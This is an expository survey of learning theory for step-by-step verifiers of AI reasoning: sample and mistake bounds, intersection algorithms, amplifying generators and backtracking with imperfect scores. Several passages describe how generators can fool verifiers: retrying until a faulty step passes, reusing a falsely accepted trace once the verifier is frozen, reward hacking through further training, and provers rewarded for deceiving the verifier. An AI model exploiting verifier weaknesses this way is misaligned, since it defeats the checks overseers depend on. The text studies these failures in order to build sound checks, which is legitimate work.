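People can often supply correct solutions even when nobody has written an exact specification. A mathematics teacher, for example, can work through hundreds of problems without being able to define what makes a step valid. Balcan and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can turn such solutions into a verifier with a soundness proof if the verifier class $H$ contains a perfect verifier, an assumption called realizability. The number of solutions needed depends heavily on the class. For two classes of about a million verifiers each, about 18,500 solutions are enough for one, while the other can take hundreds of millions.

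### Checking one step at a time

Their verifier reads a problem and the steps written so far, and judges only the newest step. If $X$ is the set of problems, $\Sigma$ the set of possible steps and $\Sigma^*$ the set of finite sequences of steps, it is a function

$$h: X \times \Sigma^* \to \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}.$$

To check a whole trace, the user runs $h$ on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The verifier accepts the trace if every answer is yes. Otherwise, the first no marks the faulty step, and later answers don't matter.

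Suppose Bob's exam asks for all solutions of $x^2 - 40x - 84 = 0$. A trace might begin with the valid step "$(x-20)^2 = 484$" and continue with "so $x - 20 = 22$", which is invalid because $x - 20$ could also be $-22$. A perfect verifier accepts the first step and rejects the second. It would also accept a trace that stopped after the first step, since the definition covers only the validity of steps. The user has to check separately whether the trace reaches an answer.

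Balcan and colleagues write $h^*$ for the perfect verifier. They bound the amount of training data needed for each of the three strengths of guarantee, and each strength uses a different kind of data.

| Guarantee | Training data |
|---|---|
| Average correctness | Random traces, right and wrong, with the first faulty step marked |
| Soundness on most problems | Random problems, each with all of its correct traces |
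| Soundness on every problem | Random problems, each with one random correct trace |

### Average correctness from labelled traces

For average correctness, a verifier makes an error on a trace if it disagrees with $h^*$ at any step up to and including the first faulty one. Rejecting a wrong trace at the wrong step therefore counts as an error. The learner receives $m$ traces from a distribution $D$ and outputs any verifier in $H$ that makes no error on them. If $H$ is finite, the learned verifier has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on $D$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

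$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

To prove this, call a verifier bad if its error rate is above $\epsilon$. The probability that a particular bad verifier makes no errors on $m$ independent traces is at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad verifiers, so the probability that any of them makes no errors is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$, which is at most $\delta$ for the $m$ above. Otherwise, every verifier that makes no errors on the traces has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, so the learner can pick any of them. Realizability guarantees that there is at least one.

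For a class of $2^{20}$ (about a million) verifiers, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 1%, the bound is $100 \times (13.86 + 4.61)$, or about 1,850 traces. Testing a single fixed verifier to the same standard would take about 460, so the other 1,390 are needed to choose among a million candidates. Doubling the class adds only 69 traces.

For infinite classes, Balcan and colleagues replace $\ln|H|$ with a quantity based on the VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs on which the verifiers in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. The bound is then proportional to $(d \ln T + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length of a trace.

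Like any guarantee of average correctness, this one covers only traces from $D$, not those of a prover that adapts to the verifier.

### Soundness when every correct trace is known

Most problems have far too many wrong traces to list. A problem with 100 possible steps has $10^{20}$ traces of length 10. To avoid listing the wrong ones, Balcan and colleagues assume that each problem has only a few correct traces and that a trusted "gold standard" reasoner supplies them all. One such reasoner is a solver for logic problems that always branches by the same rule, and so produces one trace per problem.

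The correct traces for a problem form a tree, with the problem at the root. At every point in the tree, the learner labels as wrong each step in $\Sigma$ that does not continue a correct trace. With 100 possible steps and a single correct trace of 10 steps, this creates $10 \times 99 = 990$ wrong examples.

A verifier that rejects all 990 of these examples also rejects every wrong trace. A wrong trace must leave the tree at some step, and until then it is identical to a correct trace. The step at which it leaves is therefore one of the 990 examples, so the verifier rejects the trace there.

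So a finite test can show whether a verifier is perfect on a given problem, and the counting proof also applies with problems in place of traces. For $2^{20}$ verifiers, about 1,850 random problems are enough. With 99% probability, the learned verifier then accepts every correct trace and rejects every wrong one on at least 99% of problems.

The learner has to list every wrong step, so $\Sigma$ must be finite. But if a step is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible steps, too many for any computer to list. The number of training problems would still be manageable, because the bound for classes of finite VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of $|\Sigma|$.

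The reasoner must also supply all the correct traces. If a valid argument is missing from the tree, the learner labels its first step outside the tree as wrong and trains the verifier to reject that step.

A user can also solve the problems with a verifier this strict. When each problem has one correct trace, the user can try all 100 first steps, keep the one the verifier accepts, and repeat this for each later step to reach the full solution in at most 1,000 calls. For small step sets, learning such a verifier is therefore as hard as learning to write the solutions. This no longer holds if the verifier only has to reject wrong traces once they are complete. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas that have exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false. A program can check a complete assignment quickly, but computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can find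 the satisfying assignment for every such formula.

### Accepting only what every consistent verifier accepts

Most mathematics problems have more correct solutions than anyone can list. Suppose the training data contain one random correct trace per problem. The learner can no longer create negative examples, because a step that departs from this trace may belong to another correct trace. That leaves only positive examples, which a verifier that accepts everything fits perfectly.

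Balcan and colleagues' algorithm for this case is as strict as the data allow:

1. Keep every verifier in $H$ that accepts all the training traces.
2. Accept a new trace only if every remaining verifier accepts it.

The soundness proof is short. The perfect verifier $h^*$ accepts all the training traces because they are correct, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm accepts a new trace, $h^*$ accepts it too, so the trace is correct.

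This proof involves no probability. The formal goal requires soundness only on most problems, but the algorithm is sound on every problem and against every prover, regardless of the distribution of training problems. It would be sound even with no training data. Soundness follows entirely from realizability and the correctness of the training traces.

What the data buy is completeness. Before training, any verifier in $H$ can block a trace, so the algorithm may reject nearly everything. Each training trace removes the verifiers that wrongly reject it, and the algorithm then accepts more. To accept at least a share $1-\eta$ of the correct traces on all but a share $\epsilon$ of problems, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

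$$m \ge \frac{|H|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

This bound has $|H|$ where the earlier one had $\ln|H|$ because the outcome depends on the whole set of remaining verifiers, so the proof has to count sets. If the verifiers in some set would together block a share $r$ of all correct traces, the whole set remains after training with probability at most $(1-r)^m$. $H$ has $2^{|H|}$ subsets, and $\ln 2^{|H|} = |H|\ln 2$. The denominator is $\eta\epsilon$ because, if a share $\epsilon$ of problems each lose a share $\eta$ of their correct traces, the algorithm rejects at least a share $\eta\epsilon$ of all correct traces. Balcan and colleagues corrected their original proof of this bound after Feras Saad pointed out a problem in it.

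For $2^{20}$ verifiers, a failure probability of 1%, and 90% completeness on 99% of problems, the bound is $726{,}822/0.001$, or about 730 million traces. Average correctness required 1,850 traces.

No other algorithm that is certain to be sound can accept more traces. If an algorithm accepted a trace that one of the remaining verifiers rejects, the trace could be wrong, because that verifier fits all the data and so could be $h^*$. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers that may decline to answer.

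Learning theorists have studied this kind of one-sided error for decades. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with the standard theory of learning from random examples, but it required a learner with no false acceptances, as Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026). Rivest and Sloan developed a related model in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), as did Kivinen in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error* (1995).

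### A class that forces the learner to memorise

Balcan and colleagues also prove that some classes need a number of traces proportional to $|H|$. One such class has $N$ verifiers for a single problem, whose possible traces are divided into $N$ blocks of equal size. Verifier $h_i$ accepts every trace except those in block $i$. The traces in one randomly chosen block are wrong, and all others are correct. A training trace shows that its own block is correct but does not show which of the other blocks is wrong.

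Suppose the learner must output a member of $H$. The only sound member is the one that rejects the wrong block. After $N/2$ training traces, at least half of the blocks have not appeared, and the learner can only guess which of them is wrong. It guesses right with probability at most $2/N$, or about one in 500,000 for $N = 2^{20}$. A learner confined to $H$ therefore needs a number of traces proportional to $N$ to be sound, even if completeness is not required.

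This argument does not apply to a learner that may output any verifier, because such a learner can output one that rejects everything. For these learners, Balcan and colleagues also require the verifier to accept at least half of the correct traces. After $N/4$ training traces, at most a quarter of the blocks have appeared, so the verifier must also accept traces from about $N/4$ blocks that have not. The wrong block is equally likely to be any of the at least $3N/4$ blocks that have not appeared. Whichever blocks the learner chooses, the verifier accepts a wrong trace with probability about one third. For $2^{20}$ verifiers, 262,144 traces are therefore not enough.

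The intersection algorithm accepts a trace from this class only if another trace from the same block appeared in training, so it never generalises to unseen blocks.

Most of the gap between 262,144 and 730 million comes from the stricter target. Suppose the block problem makes up just over 1% of all problems, and its correct solution is one that every verifier accepts 80% of the time and is spread over the blocks the other 20%. Then only one training trace in 500 reveals anything about a block. To reach 90% completeness on this problem, the algorithm needs half of the blocks to appear, which takes about 360 million traces. For the worst class of this size, the general bound is therefore within a factor of about two of the number of traces the algorithm needs.

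Builders have little reason to require the learned verifier to belong to $H$. The intersection of several verifiers usually lies outside $H$, so a learner confined to $H$ often can't output it. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies what confined learners can do when a small average rate of false acceptances is tolerable. For some classes, they succeed only by choosing at random among the candidates that fit the data. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether a confined learner that uses no randomness exists.

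### Twenty axioms

Another class of $2^{20}$ verifiers is far easier to learn. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of step, which Balcan and colleagues call axioms, and an unknown subset of them is valid. For each of the $2^{20}$ subsets, $H$ contains a verifier that accepts exactly the traces whose steps all come from that subset.

On this class, the algorithm keeps a list of the axioms that occur in the training traces and accepts a new trace if it uses only axioms on the list. An invalid axiom never gets onto the list, because no correct trace uses it. If a valid axiom is so rare that it never occurs in training, the algorithm rejects every trace that uses it, which reduces its completeness.

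This class is closed under intersection. If one verifier allows axioms 1 to 10 and another allows axioms 6 to 15, the traces that both accept are those that use only axioms 6 to 10, and $H$ already has a verifier for that subset. The algorithm's output is therefore always a member of $H$. The proof has to rule out only $2^{20}$ possible outputs, so the simple counting argument applies and gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\epsilon} = \frac{13.86 + 4.61}{0.001} \approx 18{,}500.$$

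This is almost 40,000 times smaller than the general bound, for the same completeness and the same number of verifiers. The number of traces required now scales with the number of axioms, so a 21st axiom would double the number of verifiers but add only about 700 traces.

Balcan and colleagues give a similar example with paths in a graph, which can model the puzzle of ferrying a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river. Each state records which bank the farmer and each item are on, so there are 16 states and 120 pairs of states. The verifier has to learn which pairs are legal moves, which gives $2^{120}$ candidate verifiers. But this class is also closed under intersection, and the formula gives about 88,000 traces.

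The intersection rule for such classes is called the Closure algorithm. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that it always achieves the best possible error bound for these classes, up to constant factors. The result also covers infinite classes such as axis-aligned rectangles, with the VC dimension in place of $\ln|H|$.

### Which classes are expensive

Before collecting any data, a builder can estimate how many positive examples a learner will need if it must never accept a wrong input. That number grows roughly in proportion to the "1-centered star number" of the verifier class $H$. This is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ traces such that some verifier in $H$ accepts all of them and, for each trace, some verifier in $H$ rejects it and accepts the rest. Hanneke and colleagues cite a theorem that the 1-centered star number equals the VC dimension of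 the smallest class that contains $H$ and is closed under intersection.

For the axioms, $k$ is 20, as shown by 20 one-step traces that each use a different axiom. For the blocks, $k$ is $2^{20}-1$, because we can take a trace from every block except one. The ordinary VC dimension does not reflect this much larger $k$. It is 20 for the axioms but only 1 for the blocks, since no verifier in the block class rejects traces from two different blocks.

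Even a single artificial neuron can take a very large number of examples to learn. A neuron with $d$ binary inputs computes their weighted sum and accepts if it reaches a threshold. For any input $v$, there are weights that make the sum equal, up to a constant, to the number of positions in which an input differs from $v$. With the threshold set at one difference, the neuron accepts everything except $v$. The class of all such neurons therefore contains, for each of the $2^d$ possible inputs, a verifier that rejects only that input, so $k$ is $2^d$, which is again about a million when $d = 20$. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can learn this class from a number of examples polynomial in $d$, even if it can also ask an expert about any binary input it chooses.

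These are worst-case results, and completeness can be much higher under a favourable distribution. For linear classifiers on real numbers, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution under which a classifier that never errs has to decline every input. But if the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, they guarantee that it answers a growing share of inputs as the training data increase. Soundness doesn't depend on the distribution in either case, so a wrong assumption about the distribution affects only completeness.

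### Applying the theory to a neural verifier

Realizability is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose one of the 20 axioms is "divide both sides by the same expression", and every training trace uses it only where the expression is not zero. The algorithm adds the axiom to its list and then accepts a trace that divides $x^2 = 3x$ by $x$ and concludes that $x = 3$, which loses the solution $x = 0$. Whether this step is valid depends on the context, so no subset of the 20 axioms is a perfect verifier, and the soundness proof does not apply. This failure is not visible in the training data, because the learned verifier correctly accepts every training trace.

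A builder can make realizability more plausible by enlarging the class, for example by using a neural network that reads the whole context. But the intersection over a larger class rejects more traces. If, for every new trace, some setting of the network's parameters accepts all the training traces and rejects the new one, then the intersection accepts only the training traces. Large networks are probably this flexible, so the sound verifier would do little more than check whether a trace was in the training set.

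A 7-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. At 1% error, the finite-class bound for average correctness is about 8 trillion traces, far more than anyone could label. The general bound for soundness is a number with more than 33 billion digits.

The algorithm would also be hard to run because nobody can enumerate the remaining verifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid this by handling one input at a time. For each new trace, the user checks whether any verifier in the class accepts all the training traces and rejects this one. This check is efficient for linear classifiers. For a neural network, a developer could try to train such a verifier. If training succeeds, rejecting the trace is the right decision. If it fails, such a verifier may still exist, so the developer has no proof that accepting the trace is safe.

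$H$ could instead be a finite set of existing language-model judges, an example Balcan and colleagues mention. With nine judges and the same targets as before, the general bound is about 10,800 traces. But the bound requires one of the nine to be perfect, and real judges sometimes reject correct traces. If a judge rejects 1% of correct traces, the chance that the algorithm still keeps it after 1,000 training traces is about 0.004%. The algorithm therefore discards strict judges and keeps lenient ones, and it never discards a judge that accepts everything. This is harmless while a perfect judge remains to reject the wrong traces, but dangerous otherwise.

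If none of the nine survives, the condition "every remaining verifier accepts" is trivially true, so a naive implementation accepts every trace. The implementation should instead reject every trace in that case. An empty set also means that no judge was perfect or that some training trace was wrong.

Without realizability, some guarantees remain for average correctness and for soundness on most problems. The learner picks the verifier with the fewest errors on the training data, and that verifier's error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best verifier in $H$. For $2^{20}$ verifiers and the same 1% targets, the proof shows that about 383,000 examples are enough, compared with 1,850 under realizability. If the best verifier in the class fails on 5% of problems, the learned one fails on at most 6%, and on those problems it may accept wrong traces. Balcan and colleagues give no such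 guarantee for the intersection algorithm without realizability.

The source of correct traces must also be error-free. A single wrong trace in the training data rules out $h^*$, because $h^*$ rejects it. In the example with 20 axioms, one wrong trace is enough to put an invalid axiom on the list permanently. A source that is right 99.9% of the time would produce about 18 wrong traces among the 18,500.

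The source also defines which traces count as correct. If all the training solutions complete the square, the verifier may reject a solution of Bob's equation that uses the quadratic formula. That is a nuisance for Bob, but if a developer uses the verifier as a training reward, it would push the model to imitate the source's methods even where the model has found better ones.

The assumptions are easiest to defend for tasks like the river puzzle, where each of a limited set of moves is either legal or illegal and an error-free source of examples exists. A person could often list the legal moves for such tasks by hand. For richer tasks, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the guarantee because of the linear lower bound, allowing the verifier up to a fixed number of false acceptances.

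## Keeping a learned verifier sound when the generator reacts to it

When a verifier rejects a step, the generator (the model that proposes the steps) usually gets another try. Suppose Bob's model writes "so $x-20=22$" and the verifier rejects this because it loses a solution. The model may then try "so $x-20=22$, taking the positive root as usual", then something else, until a step passes. The verifier soon has to judge steps that were rare or absent in its training data, and its verdicts influence which steps come next.

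A guarantee of average correctness no longer holds once the generator changes its traces in response to the verifier. The intersection algorithm stays sound, but it may reject many more correct traces. *Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, makes no assumption about where the traces come from and lets the verifier keep learning as they arrive.

### Learning from an expert's corrections

Learning proceeds in rounds:

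1. The verifier receives a problem and a reasoning trace, which an opponent may have chosen with full knowledge of the verifier.
2. The verifier either accepts the trace or names its first faulty step.
3. An expert reveals the true first faulty step, or confirms that there is none.
4. The verifier updates itself.

The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it accepts a faulty step, and a completeness mistake if it rejects a correct one. Suppose the first fault in a trace is at step 5. Naming step 7 as the first fault is a soundness mistake and naming step 3 is a completeness mistake, even though the verifier is right to reject the trace in both cases.

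The theory bounds the total number of mistakes over any number of rounds. It still assumes realizability and an expert who is never wrong. Balcan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on the class, judging whole traces gives the same mistake bounds as judging one new step at a time, so the rest of the argument can deal with single steps.

The protocol treats a trace as wrong from its first fault onwards. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this fails for reasoning with backtracking, where a later step may correct an earlier mistake. A verifier trained this way would reject such a trace at the original mistake, so a builder would first have to remove the abandoned attempts.

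### Twenty mistakes or a million

If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the learner can learn quickly by majority vote. It keeps every verifier in $H$ that has agreed with the expert so far and follows the majority of them. Whenever the majority is wrong, the expert's answer eliminates at least half of the remaining verifiers. The perfect verifier is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes, though all of them could be soundness mistakes. For a class of $2^{20}$ verifiers, the limit is 20 mistakes.

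A learner that may never accept a faulty step must reject whenever any remaining verifier rejects. Its only mistakes are rejections of correct steps, and each may eliminate only one verifier. It can therefore make up to $|H|-1$ mistakes, or 1,048,575 for the same class size.

Some classes force the learner to make that many mistakes. One example is the block class from the previous section with a single one-step trace in each block, so that each verifier rejects a different trace and exactly one trace is wrong. An opponent presents the correct traces one by one until only the wrong one is left. The learner must reject each one, because a verifier that has not yet been ruled out rejects it.

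A learner allowed one soundness mistake does far better on this class. It accepts every trace until the expert reports a fault. That fault identifies the perfect verifier, so the learner makes no further mistakes.

### The mistake tree

Balcan and colleagues generalise this by allowing the learner up to $k$ soundness mistakes. They use a tree of possible games to determine how many mistakes of both kinds an opponent can force. At each node the opponent presents a step, waits for the verdict, and has the expert reveal the opposite label. The opponent can do this only if some verifier in the class fits all the labels revealed so far.

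Take a version of the last example with four traces, A to D, of which one is wrong. The opponent presents A, then B, then C, and stops as soon as the wrong trace is known. The tree has four paths:

| Learner's verdicts, all mistaken | Wrong trace | Total mistakes | Soundness mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | A | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects A, accepts B | B | 2 | 1 |
| Rejects A and B, accepts C | C | 3 | 1 |
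| Rejects A, B and C | D | 3 | 0 |

With a budget of zero, the learner can only follow the last path and makes three mistakes. A budget of one lets it accept A and finish after one mistake.

The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, written $\text{SC-Ldim}(H,k)$, is the largest $m$ for which the opponent has a tree where every path with at most $k$ soundness mistakes contains at least $m$ mistakes in total. It extends Nick Littlestone's 1988 dimension, which counts all mistakes alike. For the four traces, it is 3 when $k=0$ and 1 when $k \ge 1$.

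The upper and lower bounds match exactly. If $\text{SC-Ldim}(H,k)=m$, some algorithm makes at most $k$ soundness mistakes and at most $m$ mistakes overall, whatever traces it receives. An opponent can force $m$ mistakes on any deterministic algorithm that stays within the same limit on soundness mistakes.

If the algorithm rejects a correct step, the verifiers that accept the step remain and the budget is still $k$. If it accepts a faulty step, the verifiers that reject the step remain and the budget drops to $k-1$. The algorithm computes the dimension in both cases and chooses the verdict that would leave the smaller dimension if wrong. That dimension must be below the current dimension $m$, because otherwise the opponent could join the trees from the two cases under the current step and get a tree of difficulty $m+1$. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Computing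 these dimensions may be infeasible for realistic classes, and Balcan and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem.

### What each allowed false acceptance saves

For a class of $n$ verifiers, the dimension is at most the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i} \le n.$$

The sum is the number of different paths that a tree of difficulty $m$ must contain, and each path needs its own verifier to fit its labels. For $n = 2^{20}$ this gives:

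| Soundness mistakes allowed ($k$) | Bound on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 or more | 20 |

Balcan and colleagues state the bound of 20 for budgets of at least 19, but their formula already gives 20 at a budget of 10. The first allowed false acceptance lowers the bound by far the most.

These numbers are exact for some natural classes. Suppose a verifier accepts a numerical approximation if its error is below some limit, and there are $2^{20}$ possible limits. The opponent can choose an error size that splits the remaining limits in any proportion, so it can build any tree with $2^{20}$ paths. Against a learner with no budget, the opponent presents a slightly larger error each time, so each needless rejection rules out only one limit.

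This class is closed under intersection, so the bound of about 18,500 from the previous section would apply if the training traces were random. That advantage disappears when an opponent chooses the order. Balcan and colleagues describe classes closed under intersection as needing no soundness budget. This is not true of the class of error limits, but it is true of their river-crossing puzzles and of the 20 axioms, where each needless rejection adds a valid axiom to the list, so a sound learner makes at most 20 mistakes.

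In other classes a small budget does not help. Balcan and colleagues analyse an infinite class in which the unknown is a direction in $d$-dimensional space. An opponent can force an unlimited number of mistakes if the budget is below $d-1$, but with a budget of $d-1$ the total is at most $d-1$.

A builder who can assign weights to mistakes may prefer to minimise their weighted total, and the paper gives matching bounds for this total too. In the class with a single wrong trace among $2^{20}$, avoiding the one false acceptance is worthwhile only if that acceptance is worse than 1,048,575 needless rejections combined.

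### A bounded number of false acceptances is not soundness

With $k=1$, the verifier accepts at most one faulty step over its whole period of use, against any generator. Over a million rounds, its false acceptance rate is at most one in a million, without any assumption about the distribution of traces.

But this is weaker than a guarantee of no false acceptances. Bob can't tell whether the answer in front of him is the exception, and the expert's correction may come after he has handed in his exam. The bound also requires the corrections to continue. If a developer freezes the verifier while it still accepts some faulty trace, a generator that finds this trace can use it repeatedly.

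An expert who checks every trace could replace the verifier, so the online protocol makes most sense as a way to train the verifier. The next question is how much of the guarantee still holds after training ends.

### Turning a weak generator into a reliable one

Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. It completes a 20-step trace correctly with probability $2^{-20}$, so checking only finished traces would take about a million attempts per success.

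With a perfect verifier for single steps, the generator can propose a step, discard it if the verifier rejects it, and try again. Each step takes two proposals on average, so a full trace takes about 40. In general, let $\alpha$ be the chance of a correct next step, $L$ the number of steps, $N$ the number of generators and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of running out of tries. Balcan and colleagues allow

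$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{NL}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

tries per step. For $\alpha = 0.5$, $L=20$, one generator and $\delta = 1\%$, this is 16 tries. The chance that all 16 fail at some step is at most $20 \times 2^{-16}$, or about 0.03%.

Several generators can also be used together on one solution. At each step, only one of them needs a chance of at least $\alpha$, so one model could write the calculus steps and another the geometry steps.

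A learned verifier makes mistakes, so it has to be trained on the steps this process produces. For each training problem, the generator and the current verifier build a trace together. The expert labels the proposed steps, and the verifier updates when it has made a mistake, which produces a series of candidate verifiers. The developer tests them on new problems, picks one with low rates of both kinds of mistake, and freezes it. The finished system outputs a complete trace, or "I don't know" if it runs out of tries.

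Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the learning algorithm's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes, and let $\gamma$ be the share of problems on which the generator has a chance of at least $\alpha$ at every step. For a chosen error level $\epsilon$, define

$$\epsilon_s = \frac{\epsilon M_s}{M_s+M_c}, \qquad \epsilon_c = \frac{\epsilon M_c}{M_s+M_c}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over training, the finished system satisfies

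$$\Pr[\text{wrong trace}] \le \epsilon_s,$$

$$\Pr[\text{"I don't know"}] \le (1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta.$$

The term $1-\gamma$ covers problems too hard for the generator, and $\delta$ covers unlucky tries. The verifier contributes $\epsilon_c$ by rejecting correct steps and $\epsilon_s$ by accepting faulty steps that lead to a dead end.

For a class of $2^{20}$ verifiers and a budget of one, we can take $M_s = 1$ and $M_c = 1{,}447$. With $\epsilon = 10\%$, the system outputs a wrong trace on at most about one problem in 14,500, and the verifier's mistakes make it abstain on at most about an additional 10% of problems. However, the number of training problems is $(M_s+M_c)/\epsilon$, again about 14,500, times a constant and logarithmic factors. Each problem can need up to 320 step labels, so the expert may have to judge millions of steps. For the 20 axioms, $M_s=0$ and $M_c=20$,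 so the system never outputs a wrong trace and $(M_s+M_c)/\epsilon$ is only 200.

Unless $M_s=0$, the guarantee is again an average over problems from a distribution. It improves on ordinary average correctness because it covers the traces that this generator writes in response to the verifier's decisions. It doesn't cover a different generator, including the same model after a developer trains it further against the frozen verifier. The reward hacking described earlier arises from such training.

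The theorem also requires "correct" to mean more than logically valid. A step can be valid and still useless, such as repeatedly adding 1 to both sides of Bob's equation. For the generator to have a chance $\alpha$ of finishing the solution from every correct prefix, the expert must reject steps that make no progress as well as invalid ones, which is harder than judging validity alone.

### Why recordings of a perfect verifier are not enough

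Live corrections take a lot of expert time, so a developer might prefer to record an expert supervising the generator and train the verifier on the recordings, which is known as behaviour cloning. But an expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings don't show how the generator reacts to a mistaken rejection.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this gap can matter, with an example that has two sets of steps. The small set has $n$ steps, of which a fixed share, say a third, are wrong. The other set is huge and contains one wrong step, $\sigma^*$. The generator mostly proposes steps from the huge set. But if the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator enters a failure mode in which it proposes $\sigma^*$ half the time.

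Suppose a learner trains on $m$ recorded sessions. The generator uses the small set so rarely that most of its steps never appear in the recordings, and $\sigma^*$ probably doesn't appear either. The learner then has three options:

- It can reject most unseen steps from the huge set. Nearly all of them are correct, so it makes many completeness mistakes.
- It can accept unseen steps from both sets. It then accepts wrong steps from the small set.
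- It can accept unseen steps from the huge set but reject those from the small set. Some of these rejections are mistaken and trigger the failure mode, and the verifier then probably accepts $\sigma^*$.

Every learner of this kind therefore has either a completeness error of at least $3/64$ or a soundness error of at least a constant times $n/m$. A learner that trains on its own interactions with the generator can reach a soundness error of about $1/m$ and a completeness error of about $n/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It encounters $\sigma^*$ during training, accepts it once, and receives the correction.

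The example is artificial because the generator's behaviour depends on whether the rejected step was correct. The constant is also small. When a third of the small set is wrong, the proved soundness error is $n/(1024m)$, so the difference shows only when $n$ is in the thousands or more.

A similar problem arises in practice with agent benchmarks. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models that judge tool-using agents, collects some errors by changing one action in a correct sequence. This gives clean labels but misses errors that build on one another over several steps. The benchmark therefore also includes runs in which the agent acts freely from the start, and a language model has to locate the error in each failed run.

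Recorded solutions can still replace the live expert if the developer has every correct trace for each problem, because a program can then use those traces to label any proposed step, as in the previous section. The generator and the learned verifier can interact freely during training, with corrections coming from the recordings.

### Backtracking when step scores are imperfect

In the system described so far, a step is final once the verifier accepts it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that can return to earlier steps. The verifier scores each unfinished output by estimating the average final reward if the model continues from there. This score doesn't measure whether a step is valid, since a flawed step can score highly if the model often recovers from it.

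Small errors in such scores can add up. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string earns a reward if it contains no *c*. The target distribution is uniform over all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. Suppose the verifier is accurate except that it overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%. If the generator picks each letter in proportion to these scores, it chooses *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 *a*'s, while a string from the target distribution almost never has more than 5,200. The generator's strings all still earn the reward, but their distribution is very far from the target.

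Their algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree of unfinished outputs and sometimes deletes the last step. Let $\pi(v \mid u)$ be the model's probability of extending the unfinished output $u$ to $v$, and let $\hat V$ be the verifier's score. From $u$, the algorithm moves

- forward to $v$ with a probability proportional to $\pi(v \mid u)\,\hat V(v)$;
- back to the previous output with a probability proportional to $\hat V(u)$.

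The algorithm also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons. Going back lets it undo a bad step that the verifier detects only after the next step.

The choice of weights makes the algorithm robust to wrong scores on unfinished outputs. If we multiply the weights at $u$ by the model's probability $\pi(u)$ of writing $u$, the link between $u$ and $v$ has the same weight, $\pi(v)\hat V(v)$, in both directions. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A finished output $y$ has only one link, so the time spent there is proportional to $\pi(y)\hat V(y)$. If $\hat V(y)$ is the exact reward for finished outputs, the walk therefore samples them from the target distribution.

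The verifier's errors do affect the running time. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every score on an unfinished output is within a factor of $1+\epsilon_V$ of the true value. The walk then needs about $L^2(1+\epsilon_V)^4$ moves for an output of $L$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished output. Repeating it until it produces a finished one raises the total to about $L^3$, but a simple change brings this back to $L^2$. For 1,000 tokens, $L^2$ is a million moves, compared with 1,000 for ordinary generation. If the reward is 0 or 1, the assumption also requires the verifier to score every dead end exactly zero.

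In experiments, VGB matched the target distribution better than step-by-step sampling on several small tasks, though it usually needed more computation. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test lengths fell from 92.2 to 69.8. The variety of tests and the types of object in them were about the same.

Later work also combines approximate scores with an exact final reward. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to models that generate continuous data, and proves that the long-run distribution is correct no matter how inaccurate the intermediate scores are. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) studies methods that develop many candidates in parallel, because backtracking must make its moves one at a time.

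The final reward therefore has to come from a sound check. For Bob's equation, substituting the answer is enough, and a poor step verifier would only slow the generator down. When the reasoning itself has to be correct, as in a written proof without a formal version, there is usually no exact reward for the finished output. Here Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that, if the scores are accurate on average, typical outputs of the target distribution keep a reasonable share of their probability. The generator may still produce wrong outputs, and someone has to tell them from the correct ones.

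## Training a verifier against a prover that tries to fool it

A verifier trained on an expert's corrections loses its guarantee if a developer then trains the generator against it. Prover-verifier games make this attack part of the training by having the two models learn together. The verifier is rewarded for correct verdicts, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its claims, whether they are true or false. The verifier is learned, unlike the handwritten verifier used for self-proving models. Ideally, training ends with a verifier that no prover can fool.

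### Who commits first

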